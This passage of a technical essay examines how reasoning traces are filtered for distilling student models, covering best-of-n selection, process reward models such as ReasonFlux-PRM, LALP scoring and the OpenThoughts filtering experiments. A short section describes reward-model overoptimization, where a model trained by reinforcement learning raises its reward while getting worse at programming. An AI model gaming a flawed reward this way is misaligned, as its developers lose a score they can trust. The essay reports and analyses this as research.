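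These figures help explain OpenR1's result. Choosing between two solutions can't improve quality by more than 0.62 standard deviations, even with a perfect judge, and correct solutions to the same problem may not differ much in quality.

Training a reward model on more preference data makes it safer to use for selecting responses, but the improvement is slow. Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as true quality and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the smaller models for best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The largest gain each small model could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, training on ten times as many pairs as DeepSeek's 66,000 would increase it by about 10%.

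Stronger selection can make the responses worse when the reward model has a systematic flaw that only unusual responses trigger, but never when its errors are random like those in the example above. With such a flaw, optimizing against the score beyond a certain point lowers true quality, a problem that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named.

### Why filtering reveals fewer flaws than reinforcement learning

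Suppose one response in a thousand contains a pattern that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. A developer who samples four responses per prompt has a 0.4% chance of selecting such a response. With a thousand samples, the chance is 63%. Because the teacher isn't being trained, the pattern never becomes more common in its responses.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded patterns more likely to appear again. This is how DeepSeek's reward could keep rising while its model got worse at programming.

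Best-of-n filtering is safer than reinforcement learning mainly because it stops early, at a KL divergence of 0.64 for the best of four. It is not inherently more resistant to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that, as KL divergence grows, best-of-n both improves and overoptimizes faster than reinforcement learning.

A reward model's benchmark score is also a better predictor of how well it selects responses than of how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the responses they chose. The researchers then used 17 reward models for training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores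 from about 50 to 68 gave similar results, and some high scorers built on a different model from the one being trained gave little or no improvement.

Repeated filtering can bring back the feedback loop. Meta's developers did this for Llama 2, sampling from the latest model at each stage and later also using the best samples from all earlier rounds. A flaw that adds 48 words to the average response in one round can then add more in the next, because the model starts from longer responses.

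## ReasonFlux-PRM: choosing among traces that reach the right answer

Suppose a teacher is solving 2(x − 3) = 10. It expands the left side with the wrong sign and writes 2x + 6 = 10. It then moves the 6 to the other side without changing its sign, which gives 2x = 16 and x = 8. The two errors cancel, so the answer is right. The trace passes a comparison with the reference answer, and SFT trains the student on both errors. If the student picks up only the second, it will solve 2x + 6 = 10 as x = 8 instead of x = 2.

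One remedy is to score the steps as well as the answer, as ReasonFlux-PRM does to choose training data. Researchers from three American universities and ByteDance released it in June 2025. How much it can help depends partly on how common bad steps are in traces with right answers.

### How often right answers rest on bad steps

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, wrote for 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students read each solution alongside an official one, and every judgement went through three rounds of review. Of the 117 solutions with right answers, 49.6% had sound reasoning, but none of the 13 for International Mathematical Olympiad problems did.

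The standard counted logical gaps as flaws, so a solution that found the right maximum without proving it was the maximum would fail. The paper also misstates one of its results. Its text gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA dataset used for SFT, but in its table 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which means the other 42.3% of right answers had flawed reasoning.

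An automated estimate is lower. In *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B reviewed solutions with correct answers from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and found flaws in 20–40% of the solutions. However, a separate test in the paper found that model judges are often too critical, with many flagging trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a rubric that separates flaws that the answer depends on from harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 independently used it to grade 239 correct AIME solutions and agreed on 228. This agreement is reassuring, although two models can miss the same error.

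The flaws vary a lot in how much harm they could do. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the flaws in a small model's solutions that reached the right answer into six kinds, with help from four annotators. The most common was skipping a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Some errors don't affect the answer, such as writing x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. Others reach the right answer by coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

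In a "miracle step", the derivation stalls and the model then states the right result without deriving it. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model has often memorized the answer. When they made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. A student trained on such a trace learns from a derivation that doesn't lead to its conclusion, and the student may not have memorized the answer.

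Stronger models make fewer of these errors. They were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model's reasoning had been flawed every time it reached the right answer. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 came from flawed reasoning. The models date from 2025 and the problems were chosen to be difficult, so current teachers probably do better on ordinary problems.

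### How process reward models score steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a response as well as the whole. Responses don't divide naturally into steps, so developers choose how to split them. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the text at blank lines in *ReasonFlux-PRM*. Guo and colleagues also merged pieces of fewer than 12 tokens with their neighbours.

Training a PRM requires a label for each step. People can supply these labels, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. These labels can be wrong in either direction. In the equation above, a completion that repeats the second sign error reaches 8, which counts in favour of the false line 2x + 6 = 10. On a hard problem, a correct step may get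 a bad label because the model can't finish the solution.

The other common source of labels is an LLM judge. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo labels produced worse PRMs than labels from a judge or people. The researchers then kept only the samples on which the judge and the Monte Carlo estimate agreed about where the error was. About 40% of 860,000 samples remained, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

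Judges' labels also need checking. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) presents a PRM for reasoning in which the model revisits its own steps. For that paper, human annotators accepted a judge's label only if both the verdict and the explanation were reasonable.

A developer who wants to rank whole traces has to combine the step scores. If four steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the mean is 0.78, the minimum is 0.1, and the product is 0.08. With 199 good steps and one bad one, the mean is 0.946, so the error barely lowers it. The product becomes tiny in long traces even when every step is good, since 200 steps that all score 0.95 give about 0.00004. Zou and colleagues used the mean to compare existing PRMs, but R1's traces often have more than 200 steps. A mean over that many steps mostly measures the general quality of the text and is poor at detecting a single fatal error.

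### Why long exploratory traces confuse older PRMs

Like ordinary reward models, most PRMs before ReasonFlux-PRM were trained on short, tidy responses, not the long thinking texts that precede them. In one trace that Zou and colleagues reproduce, the model is combining two capacitors in series. It writes that it first considered adding the capacitances, notes that this rule is for capacitors in parallel, and uses the correct formula. Mentioning the wrong formula is part of sound reasoning here, but a PRM trained only on finished solutions, where that formula would be an error, has little basis for recognizing this.

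Thinking texts also contain abandoned attempts and assumptions that the model never returns to, and each step is less closely connected to the one before. A PRM may give these passages low scores because they are unlike its training data, whether or not they contain mistakes.

To test this, Zou and colleagues applied Alibaba's large PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, to traces by R1 and Google's Gemini for the same 1,000 problems. The scores for the two teachers' thinking texts overlapped heavily, while those for their final responses were easier to tell apart. The researchers treat separation between the two teachers' scores as a sign that the PRM recognises quality. This assumes that one teacher's traces are better, but a PRM could also separate the teachers by style.

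### What ReasonFlux-PRM measures

ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict two kinds of score. The step-level score has three parts:

- Alignment is the similarity in meaning between a step in the thinking text and the corresponding step in the final response.
- Quality is GPT-4o's judgement of whether the step is logically sound.
- Coherence is high if the step resembles the previous one more than it resembles steps from unrelated traces.

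Only the quality score directly concerns truth. The alignment formula also assumes that the thinking text and the response have the same number of steps, which is unlikely for long traces with abandoned attempts.

ReasonFlux-PRM combines the three scores using softmax weights, which give the highest score the most weight. Suppose a step gets 0.9 for alignment, 0.1 for quality and 0.9 for coherence. A plain average would be 0.63, but the softmax gives 0.75. A false step that stays on topic can therefore get a fairly good target score.

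For the trajectory-level score, GPT-4o summarises the trace as a template, a short list of the main steps in its strategy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then tries the problem five times using the template, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. This rewards strategies that a small model can carry out, but also easy problems, which the small model might solve with almost any template.

The training data came from OpenThoughts-114K, a public set of R1 traces. The paper's introduction gives the training set size as 10,000 examples, while the appendix describes 1,000 with both kinds of score. The developers trained versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. To rank traces for SFT, they multiply the trajectory score by a weight α and add the mean step score.

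### The SFT experiment

Zou and colleagues ranked about 59,000 Gemini traces with each PRM and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on 1,000 random traces and on s1k, a human-curated set of 1,000. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. The scores are percentages, and the last column is the mean of the other four.

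| Traces chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 | 30.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 | 44.1 |
| The same 72B model, final responses only | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
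| People (s1k) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 | 46.7 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 | 51.4 |

Two of the older PRMs did worse on average than random choice. ReasonFlux-PRM did best, and on MATH-500 the 1,000 traces it chose produced a better student than all 59,000 did.

The abstract reports an average gain of 12.1% in supervised fine-tuning but doesn't name the baseline. In the table, ReasonFlux-PRM's mean is 4.7 points above s1k's, 7.3 above the 72B PRM's, 11.6 above the 7B Qwen PRM's and 16.4 above random choice. The closest match to the reported gain is its average lead over all seven alternatives, 12.0 points. If that is the source, the two PRMs that did worse than random raise the figure considerably. The 4.7-point lead over the human-curated s1k is more informative.

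Even this lead is uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gain there is two problems. The results also depend on α. With α at 0.8, the student scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.6% on MATH-500. With α at 1.0, it scored 33.3% and 84.8%. The main table reports 40.0% and 84.8% together, though no single setting in the published comparison gives both. The gains on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond are harder to dismiss because they amount to about 30 and 12 questions.

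It is also unclear which traces the selector was choosing between. Each PRM picked its own 1,000 problems, so the sets may have differed in difficulty and subject. Zou and colleagues call the pool raw and describe no answer check, so part of the gain may come from excluding traces with wrong answers. One appendix lists the pool as OpenThoughts-114K instead of the Gemini traces. If ReasonFlux-PRM chose from R1's traces and the other PRMs chose from Gemini's, the experiment also compared two teachers.

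Other evidence suggests that ReasonFlux-PRM isn't especially good at finding invalid reasoning behind right answers. Mang and colleagues tested it on this task, and it had an F1 score of 0.38 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). Their own model, which grades each solution against a rubric for that problem, scored 0.69. Its lead is unsurprising because they built it for this task, but Qwen3-4B, a small model prompted with a list of common flaws, also beat ReasonFlux-PRM with a score of 0.55.

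### Selectors that don't judge truth

A developer can also choose traces by features unrelated to whether a step is true. In April 2026, for example, Li and colleagues filtered R1's traces using two measures of branching. The first was the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" or "alternatively". The second compared the number of steps in R1's trace with the number in gpt-oss-120b's trace for the same problem.

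Their average gain of 3.6 points is the largest among fifteen combinations of student, context length and filter. For that result, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 90% of traces with the fewest branching words and let it write up to 96,000 tokens per answer. Across all fifteen, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 points and averaged 1.7. Students trained on the traces with the most branching words always did worse than students trained on the full set.

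Trace length doesn't explain the result. When Li and colleagues instead removed the longest fifth of the traces, scores fell by 2.9 to 6.5 points, perhaps because the longest traces belong to the hardest problems.

They also deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace, which must break many arguments. Students trained on the damaged R1 traces did about as well as before, and on a few benchmarks slightly better. Students trained on the damaged gpt-oss traces lost more. An unbroken chain of reasoning seems to matter much more when the trace is mostly deduction than when many of its steps are detours.

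*The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) uses the student to select traces. An existing method picks the trace to which the untrained student gives the highest average probability per token. This works when all the traces come from one teacher, but it fails with long traces from several teachers, because text becomes easier to predict once it repeats itself. In one trace that calculates 177 three times, the student gave the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90% the second and 99.99% the third. Repeated mistakes also become more probable. In "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the first 3 had a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%.

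Their alternative, local average log probability (LALP), hides most of the earlier text. A separate model, GLM-4.5-Air, divides the trace y into p steps, s₁ to s_p. The score is then

LALP(y) = (1/p) Σᵢ (1/|sᵢ|) Σₜ log P(sᵢ,ₜ | x, the previous k steps, the earlier tokens of sᵢ)

where x is the problem, |sᵢ| is the number of tokens in step i, sᵢ,ₜ is its t-th token, and P is the student's probability before fine-tuning. Every step counts equally, however long it is.

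Just and colleagues pooled traces with verified answers from R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B for 817 problems, and kept one trace per problem. A 32-billion-parameter student averaged 72.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks when the traces were selected by LALP, 65.1% when they were selected at random and 63.2% when they were selected by whole-trace probability. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the averages were 44.0%, 40.7% and 41.2%, respectively.

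The gain over random choice is large for the bigger student, but most of it may come from choosing the right teacher. That student scored 71.9% when all of its traces came from QwQ, 0.7 points less than with LALP. LALP is still useful, since its scores on 200 problems were enough to identify QwQ as the best teacher before any training.

Just and colleagues acknowledge that LALP can't detect an early error if the later steps are consistent with it. For example, if a trace starts from a misreading of the question and the later steps follow correctly from that misreading, each of those steps looks fine on its own.

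### Three teachers and 1.89 million queries

The AM team compared teachers on a much larger scale in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (Tian, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The team gave the same 1.89 million queries to DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and its own AM-Thinking-v1. Each teacher generated responses to each query until one scored at least 0.9 on checks like those the team had used for DeepDistill. The team then trained Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's responses.

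| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3% | 72.2% | 98.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.4% | 62.2% | 93.9% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 52.8% | 95.8% | 57.0% |

Changing the teacher moved the AIME 2025 score by almost 20 points, even though the queries were the same and every response was verified. The teacher's strength doesn't fully explain this, because the better student came from a 32-billion-parameter teacher that *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes as only approaching the performance of the much larger Qwen3 model.

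One possible reason is that AM-Thinking-v1's text suited the student. AM-Thinking-v1 is the same size as the student and also comes from an open base model. Its responses had the lowest average perplexity under a 32-billion-parameter language model, at 2.5, compared with 2.9 for R1 and 3.0 for Qwen3. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower means more predictable.) The student trained on its responses also had the lowest training loss.

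Tian and colleagues take the low loss as a sign of good data. But Just and colleagues found that the traces with the lower training loss produced the weaker student, and Li and colleagues found the same with R1 and gpt-oss. Predictability alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a teacher. The AM team was also testing its own model, and it didn't measure how many of the verified traces contained invalid steps.

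### Valid reasoning or text that suits the student

None of these experiments shows that a selector helps by removing invalid reasoning. The branching filter and LALP don't check whether the reasoning is valid. ReasonFlux-PRM checks this in part, but its trajectory score also measures whether a Qwen model can use the trace's strategy, and the student in its SFT experiment was another Qwen model.

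The evidence that validity matters is stronger for reinforcement learning than for SFT. When Ding and colleagues penalised right answers with flawed reasoning as if they were wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024. Mang and colleagues rewarded a model according to their rubrics instead of its final answers. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and judged soundness in that test, although the researchers checked its judgments against human ones. For SFT, the closest evidence is still Ho and colleagues' small experiment, in which hand-checked traces beat an equal number of traces with right answers.

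Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking several thousand valid traces and adding a pair of cancelling errors to a copy of each. The problem, the answer and nearly all the wording would stay the same. If students trained on the valid traces did better, validity would be the most likely reason. An error is usually less predictable than the correct step, so the researchers would also need a control, such as valid traces with equally unexpected wording in the same places.

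A second comparison could use only valid traces. Researchers would choose one set that is natural for a Qwen student and another that is natural for a Llama student, then train each student on each set separately. If each student did best on its own set, the selector would be matching text to the student. If both did best on the same set, those traces would have a more general advantage. Either experiment would require grading the students' steps as well as their answers, because a student that has learned to make errors that cancel out can still score well on a benchmark.

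## OpenThoughts: does filtering the answers improve the student?

The simplest test of a verifier is to train one student on the traces it accepts and another on everything the teacher wrote. The OpenThoughts project, a collaboration between universities, the company Bespoke Labs and other groups, published such tests twice in 2025, and the results seem to conflict. In February, a 32-billion-parameter student did better when trained on 114,000 verified traces than on all 173,000. In June, the project released a new dataset, OpenThoughts3, and left its answers unfiltered after trying eight ways to filter them.

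### The verified and unverified students

For the February dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, DeepSeek-R1 answered 173,000 questions. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports that code had to pass existing test cases and that a language model judged R1's mathematics attempts against reference solutions. This left 89,000 traces in mathematics, 20,000 in code, 4,000 in science and 1,000 in puzzles. The developers did not check the science traces.

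They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set for three epochs (passes through the data) and made the same comparison with 7-billion-parameter students. The unverified model's Hugging Face page lists the scores as percentages.

| Student | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, first paper | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, verified | 114,000 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 | 68.9 |
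| 32B, unverified | 173,000 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| 7B, verified | 114,000 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 84.4 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| 7B, unverified | 173,000 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 83.0 | 39.4 | 43.8 |

Nearly all of the larger student's advantage is on AIME. The first 2025 exam has only 15 problems, so the 9.3-point gap is 1.4 problems, averaged over five runs. On the other three benchmarks, the two 32B students score within a point of each other.

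*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared the same four students on a broader set of eight benchmarks: three in mathematics, three in code and two in science.

| Student | All eight | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, verified | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 63.7 |
| 32B, unverified | 62.1 ± 0.3 | 81.4 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| 7B, verified | 41.9 ± 0.6 | 62.0 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
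| 7B, unverified | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 64.6 | 24.2 | 46.9 |

Verification raised the 32B student's average by 2.4 points and lowered the 7B student's by 3.1. The conflict was therefore already present in the February data, which predates OpenThoughts3.

In both comparisons, the verified student trained on a third fewer traces. This makes the 32B result more impressive, since the benefit of cleaner data outweighed the loss of 59,000 examples. The 7B student may simply have needed more text, so its result doesn't show that wrong traces help a small student.

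The science scores give reason to be cautious about both results. The developers left the science traces unfiltered, yet the science average rose by 3.2 points at 32B and fell by 5.0 at 7B. Changes in the mathematics and code traces could have affected science, but such large changes in opposite directions suggest that chance differences between training runs also affected the scores. The two 32B runs also used different clusters, so their training settings may not have matched exactly.

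### The judge against Math-Verify

Bespoke Labs reports that the language-model judge accepted more traces than Math-Verify, the rule-based program used for OpenR1-Math, and that students trained on the traces it accepted performed better. An appendix by Guha and colleagues lists 114,000 traces in the judge's set and 83,000 in Math-Verify's. If both sets included the same 25,000 non-mathematics traces, the judge accepted about 89,000 mathematics traces and Math-Verify about 58,000.

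On MATH-500, the student trained on the judge's set scored 84.4% and the other student 55.0%. Most of that gap came from the program that scored the benchmark. With Math-Verify as the scorer, the figures were 89.0% and 82.2%, so the older scoring program had evidently been rejecting many of the second student's correct answers. The judge's advantage on AIME is harder to explain away, because it grew from 8.3 points to 21.3 with the better scorer. (The appendix labels these AIME results as 2025, but one of them matches the 2024 score on the model's page.)

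This is good evidence that a developer with these data should have chosen the judge, but weaker evidence that the judge was more accurate. The student trained on the traces Math-Verify kept had 31,000 fewer of them, and nobody trained a student on a random 83,000 of the judge's traces to control for this difference. The 7B results are consistent with the student doing better the more traces it had, whatever the filter.

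Another of the project's experiments fits this pattern. The developers removed proof questions from OpenThoughts-114k, since a check on numerical answers can't verify a proof, and the 7B student's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. (The paper's caption gives the loss as 5.6 points, which doesn't match the table above it.) Oddly, most of the fall was in programming. The mathematics score fell by 1.6 points, well within the noise.

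### The OpenThoughts3 experiment

The June experiment controlled for the amount of data. For each of mathematics, code and science, Guha and colleagues had R1 generate 63,200 answers, 16 per question. They applied a filter, sampled 31,600 of the remaining question-and-answer pairs, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They scored each student on the same eight benchmarks.

One baseline student trained on a random 31,600 answers, so it had as much data as the filtered students. The other trained on all 63,200 answers, which is twice as much data for the same amount of teacher compute.

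Each column below shows students trained on one subject and tested on that subject's benchmarks. Each standard error comes from testing one trained student repeatedly.

| Filter | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (63,200 answers) | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 51.9 ± 0.7 |
| Random half | 64.8 ± 0.9 | 25.1 ± 0.5 | 48.8 ± 0.7 |
| GPT verification | 61.4 ± 1.1 | 25.5 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 1.0 |
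| Majority consensus | 62.3 ± 0.8 | 26.6 ± 0.2 | 47.1 ± 0.9 |
| fastText classifier | 62.8 ± 1.4 | 27.2 ± 0.5 | 47.7 ± 0.5 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 26.5 ± 0.5 | 47.5 ± 0.4 |
| Longest 8 of 16 | 63.9 ± 1.4 | 26.9 ± 0.4 | 48.8 ± 0.7 |
| Only one language | 63.1 ± 1.0 | 26.2 ± 0.5 | 47.6 ± 0.9 |
| No long paragraphs | 64.5 ± 0.9 | 19.6 ± 0.2 | 45.7 ± 1.2 |
| Marked as Python | not tried | 27.8 ± 0.3 | not tried |

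In mathematics, no filter beat random selection. GPT verification, the filter that checks correctness most directly, did worst, at 3.4 points below random.

For code, by contrast, seven of the eight filters beat the random half, and keeping only answers with a block of code marked as Python gave the highest code score. The researchers chose between strategies by their average over all eight benchmarks, where the fastText classifier came first with 42.3, just ahead of no filter at 42.2. For science, keeping the longest answers was the best filter by that average, scoring 37.5 against 36.5 for random selection and 38.3 for no filter. On the science benchmarks alone, it only tied with random selection.

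Guha and colleagues conclude that no filter outperformed the baseline that uses every answer. This comparison is a fair basis for choosing a pipeline, since the teacher has already written all 63,200 answers. But the unfiltered student had twice as many traces, so the comparison doesn't test whether filtered traces are better, one for one. The random half is the right baseline for that, and in code the filters mostly did better than it.

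The random half's score of 25.1 is the least believable number in the code column. The shortest eight answers and the longest eight make up the full set. Students trained on those halves scored 26.5 and 26.9, and the student trained on everything scored 27.4, so a random mixture of the two halves should not score that low. The most likely explanation is an unlucky training run. The paper also gives two scores for R1 as a mathematics teacher, 64.8 in the main text and 62.5 in an appendix. If scores normally vary by around 2 points between runs, most of the differences in the table mean very little. GPT verification's 3.4-point deficit in mathematics is somewhat larger, but it is the most extreme of seven comparisons with the random half.

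The clearest exception is the filter that removes answers with long paragraphs, which DeepSeek also used on R1's training data. It lowered the code student's score by 5.5 points. The programming scores of students trained on mathematics fell further, averaging 5.7 compared with 14.9 under random selection.

### What information the filters used

None of these filters compared an answer with a reference, and none ran a program.

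In GPT verification, GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, received the question and R1's answer and judged whether the answer was correct. To do this, it had to solve the problem itself or find a mistake in the work of a much stronger reasoner. For majority consensus in mathematics, it received the last 1,000 characters of each of the 16 answers and listed those that shared the most common result. For code, it had to read 16 programs and decide which were functionally equivalent.

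The other filters didn't check whether answers were correct. The fastText classifier, a fast program that sorts text by its words and word pairs, was trained to distinguish R1's responses from GPT-4o-mini's. Since R1 had written every answer in the experiment, the classifier in effect selected the answers that sounded most like R1.

The February judge had a reference solution, and that makes its task far easier. Suppose R1 is right 70% of the time. A judge with a reference might accept 95% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, and then 99% of the kept traces are right. A judge without one might accept 80% of right answers and half of the wrong ones, and then only 79% are right. The second judge has discarded a fifth of the good traces for a 9-point improvement in the data, and it has probably lost more of them on hard problems, where a weak judge is least able to follow a correct argument.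 (The rates are invented, since the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o-mini was wrong.)

An earlier experiment with code had the same weakness. The developers asked GPT-4o-mini to write a unit test for each Python answer. They then trained one student on 16,000 examples that passed and another on 16,000 random ones. The student trained on passing examples scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, and the other scored 38.5%. As with OpenCodeInstruct, the procedure did not establish that the tests were correct.

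OpenThoughts3 therefore supports reasonably well the narrow claim that a small model's opinion of an answer, or its count of which answers agree, isn't worth using to select training data for a 7-billion-parameter student. The experiment never compared answers with trusted ones, so it doesn't show that doing so is useless. In the ICLR version, Guha and colleagues (2026) still write that none of their "verification and answer filtering methods" gave significant improvements, which a reader could easily take to include checks against reference answers and real test cases.

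### Why the results differ

A difference in teachers can't explain the conflict, because R1 generated the traces in both experiments. The project switched to QwQ-32B only after it had finished testing filters.

Student size has the most direct support. The February comparison used the same two datasets at both sizes, and verification helped only the larger student. OpenThoughts3 tested its filters only on a 7B model, the size at which even data verified by a judge with reference solutions had failed to beat the larger unverified set. It is less clear why size should matter. A large student may learn what it needs from fewer examples and then be held back by errors, while a small one still benefits from more examples. This is only a guess, because each combination had just one training run.

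Other evidence suggests that filtering can help small students. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) describes a three-part distillation method tested on students from the Mistral and Gemma families. The quality filter, which removes traces with wrong final answers or spurious steps, contributed most consistently of the three parts. Its effect was largest on ANLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another. These tasks have only a few possible answers, so they are quite different from competition mathematics.

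Verifier quality is a plausible second cause, but the project's data can't separate its effect from those of the other possible causes. The closest to a direct comparison is a side experiment in law. R1 classified Supreme Court opinions from 2,000 cases as conservative, liberal or neither, with five attempts per case. One Qwen2.5-7B student trained on the 8,300 traces that agreed with R1's majority answer, and another on the 7,360 that agreed with expert labels. They scored 81.9% and 82.8% respectively on about 1,500 test cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Both beat R1, which scored 73.9%.

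If both filters ran on the same 10,000 traces, at least 940 of the traces that majority voting kept had the wrong label. They made up at least 11% of that student's training set, but the student did only slightly worse. This suggests that a 7B student can tolerate a fair number of wrong traces, at least on a task with three possible answers. The experiment had no unfiltered student, so it can't show whether either filter was worth using.

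The problems also changed. OpenThoughts-114k drew on problems with reference solutions and test cases. OpenThoughts3 took its mathematics questions from a synthetic set based on MATH, and much of the rest from sources where trusted answers are hard to find, including a physics forum and a forum for writing the shortest program. No experiment applied the same filter to both kinds of question.

The number of answers per question should have had the opposite effect. In February, rejecting R1's answer usually removed the question from the dataset, which makes a filter favour easy problems. In June, each question had 16 answers, so it could stay in the dataset after some were rejected, and the filters should have skewed the mix of questions less. A wrong trace may also do less harm when the training set contains right answers to the same question, but the project didn't test this.

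Researchers could settle the question by training 7B and 32B students on the verified 114,000 of the 173,000 original traces and on a random 114,000 from the same pool, with several runs of each. This would separate the effect of correctness from the effect of dataset size. The project has released both the original and verified datasets, so training would be the only large expense.

### What a discarded trace costs

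Guha and colleagues report that generating 31,600 answers through DeepSeek's paid service cost roughly $300, or just under one cent each. At that rate, the 173,000 traces for OpenThoughts-114k would cost about $1,640, including $560 for traces the verifier rejected. Each verified trace would then cost about 1.4 cents.

Filtering probably wastes a larger share of the tokens than of the traces, because wrong answers tend to be long. On AIME 2024, the correct responses of OpenThinker-7B, the verified 7B student, averaged about 9,000 tokens and its incorrect ones about 19,500. If R1's rejected traces were also twice as long as its accepted ones, the third of traces that the verifier discarded contained about half of the tokens the developers paid for.

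Discarding long traces to save money, regardless of whether they are right, would be a mistake. In a test with 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, removing every trace over 8,192 tokens lowered the average on four benchmarks from 51.4 to 42.3. That filter shrank the dataset and presumably removed the hardest questions. By contrast, keeping the eight shortest answers to each question lowered the mathematics student's score by only about a point relative to random selection.

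QwQ-32B needed 22,000 hours on H100 GPUs to generate the full dataset of 1.2 million traces. If the developers had used a filter that rejected a third of the traces, they would have had to generate 1.8 million to end up with the same number, which would have taken 11,000 more GPU hours. But training on all 1.8 million without a filter would also take longer. One training run on 1.2 million traces took 25,000 hours on A100s, an older and slower chip, and another 600,000 traces would add roughly 12,500. A filter therefore makes more sense for a developer who plans many training runs on one dataset than for one whose main expense is the teacher. Bespoke Labs made a version of the argument against filtering in February, noting that unverified data are easier to scale.

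Other choices had much larger effects than any answer filter. Before generating R1's answers, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini respond to each mathematics question and kept the questions with the longest responses. This raised the mathematics average from 56.6, for randomly chosen questions, to 66.0. Changing the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B raised the mathematics average from 64.8 to 71.6, although R1 scores slightly higher than QwQ-32B on average over twelve benchmarks (65.3 against 64.2). The final 7B student, trained on the 1.2 million unfiltered traces, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's own 7B student, which was trained on rejection-sampled data. The questions, the teacher and the amount of data also differed, so this isn't evidence against rejection sampling, but it shows that a dataset without an answer filter can produce a strong small model.

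## Students trained only on traces with wrong answers

OpenThoughts found that a few traces with wrong answers in the mix often do little harm. In a harsher test, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on mathematics traces with wrong answers in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. These students were almost as accurate as students trained only on correct traces.

### Two sets from one teacher

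Yu's team randomly drew 3,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a public mathematics dataset. Qwen3-4B generated 16 traces for each problem with its thinking mode switched off. Math-Verify marked 22,222 of the traces correct and 25,778 wrong. The team then fine-tuned four small models on each set for three epochs and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy with the standard SFT loss.

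| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
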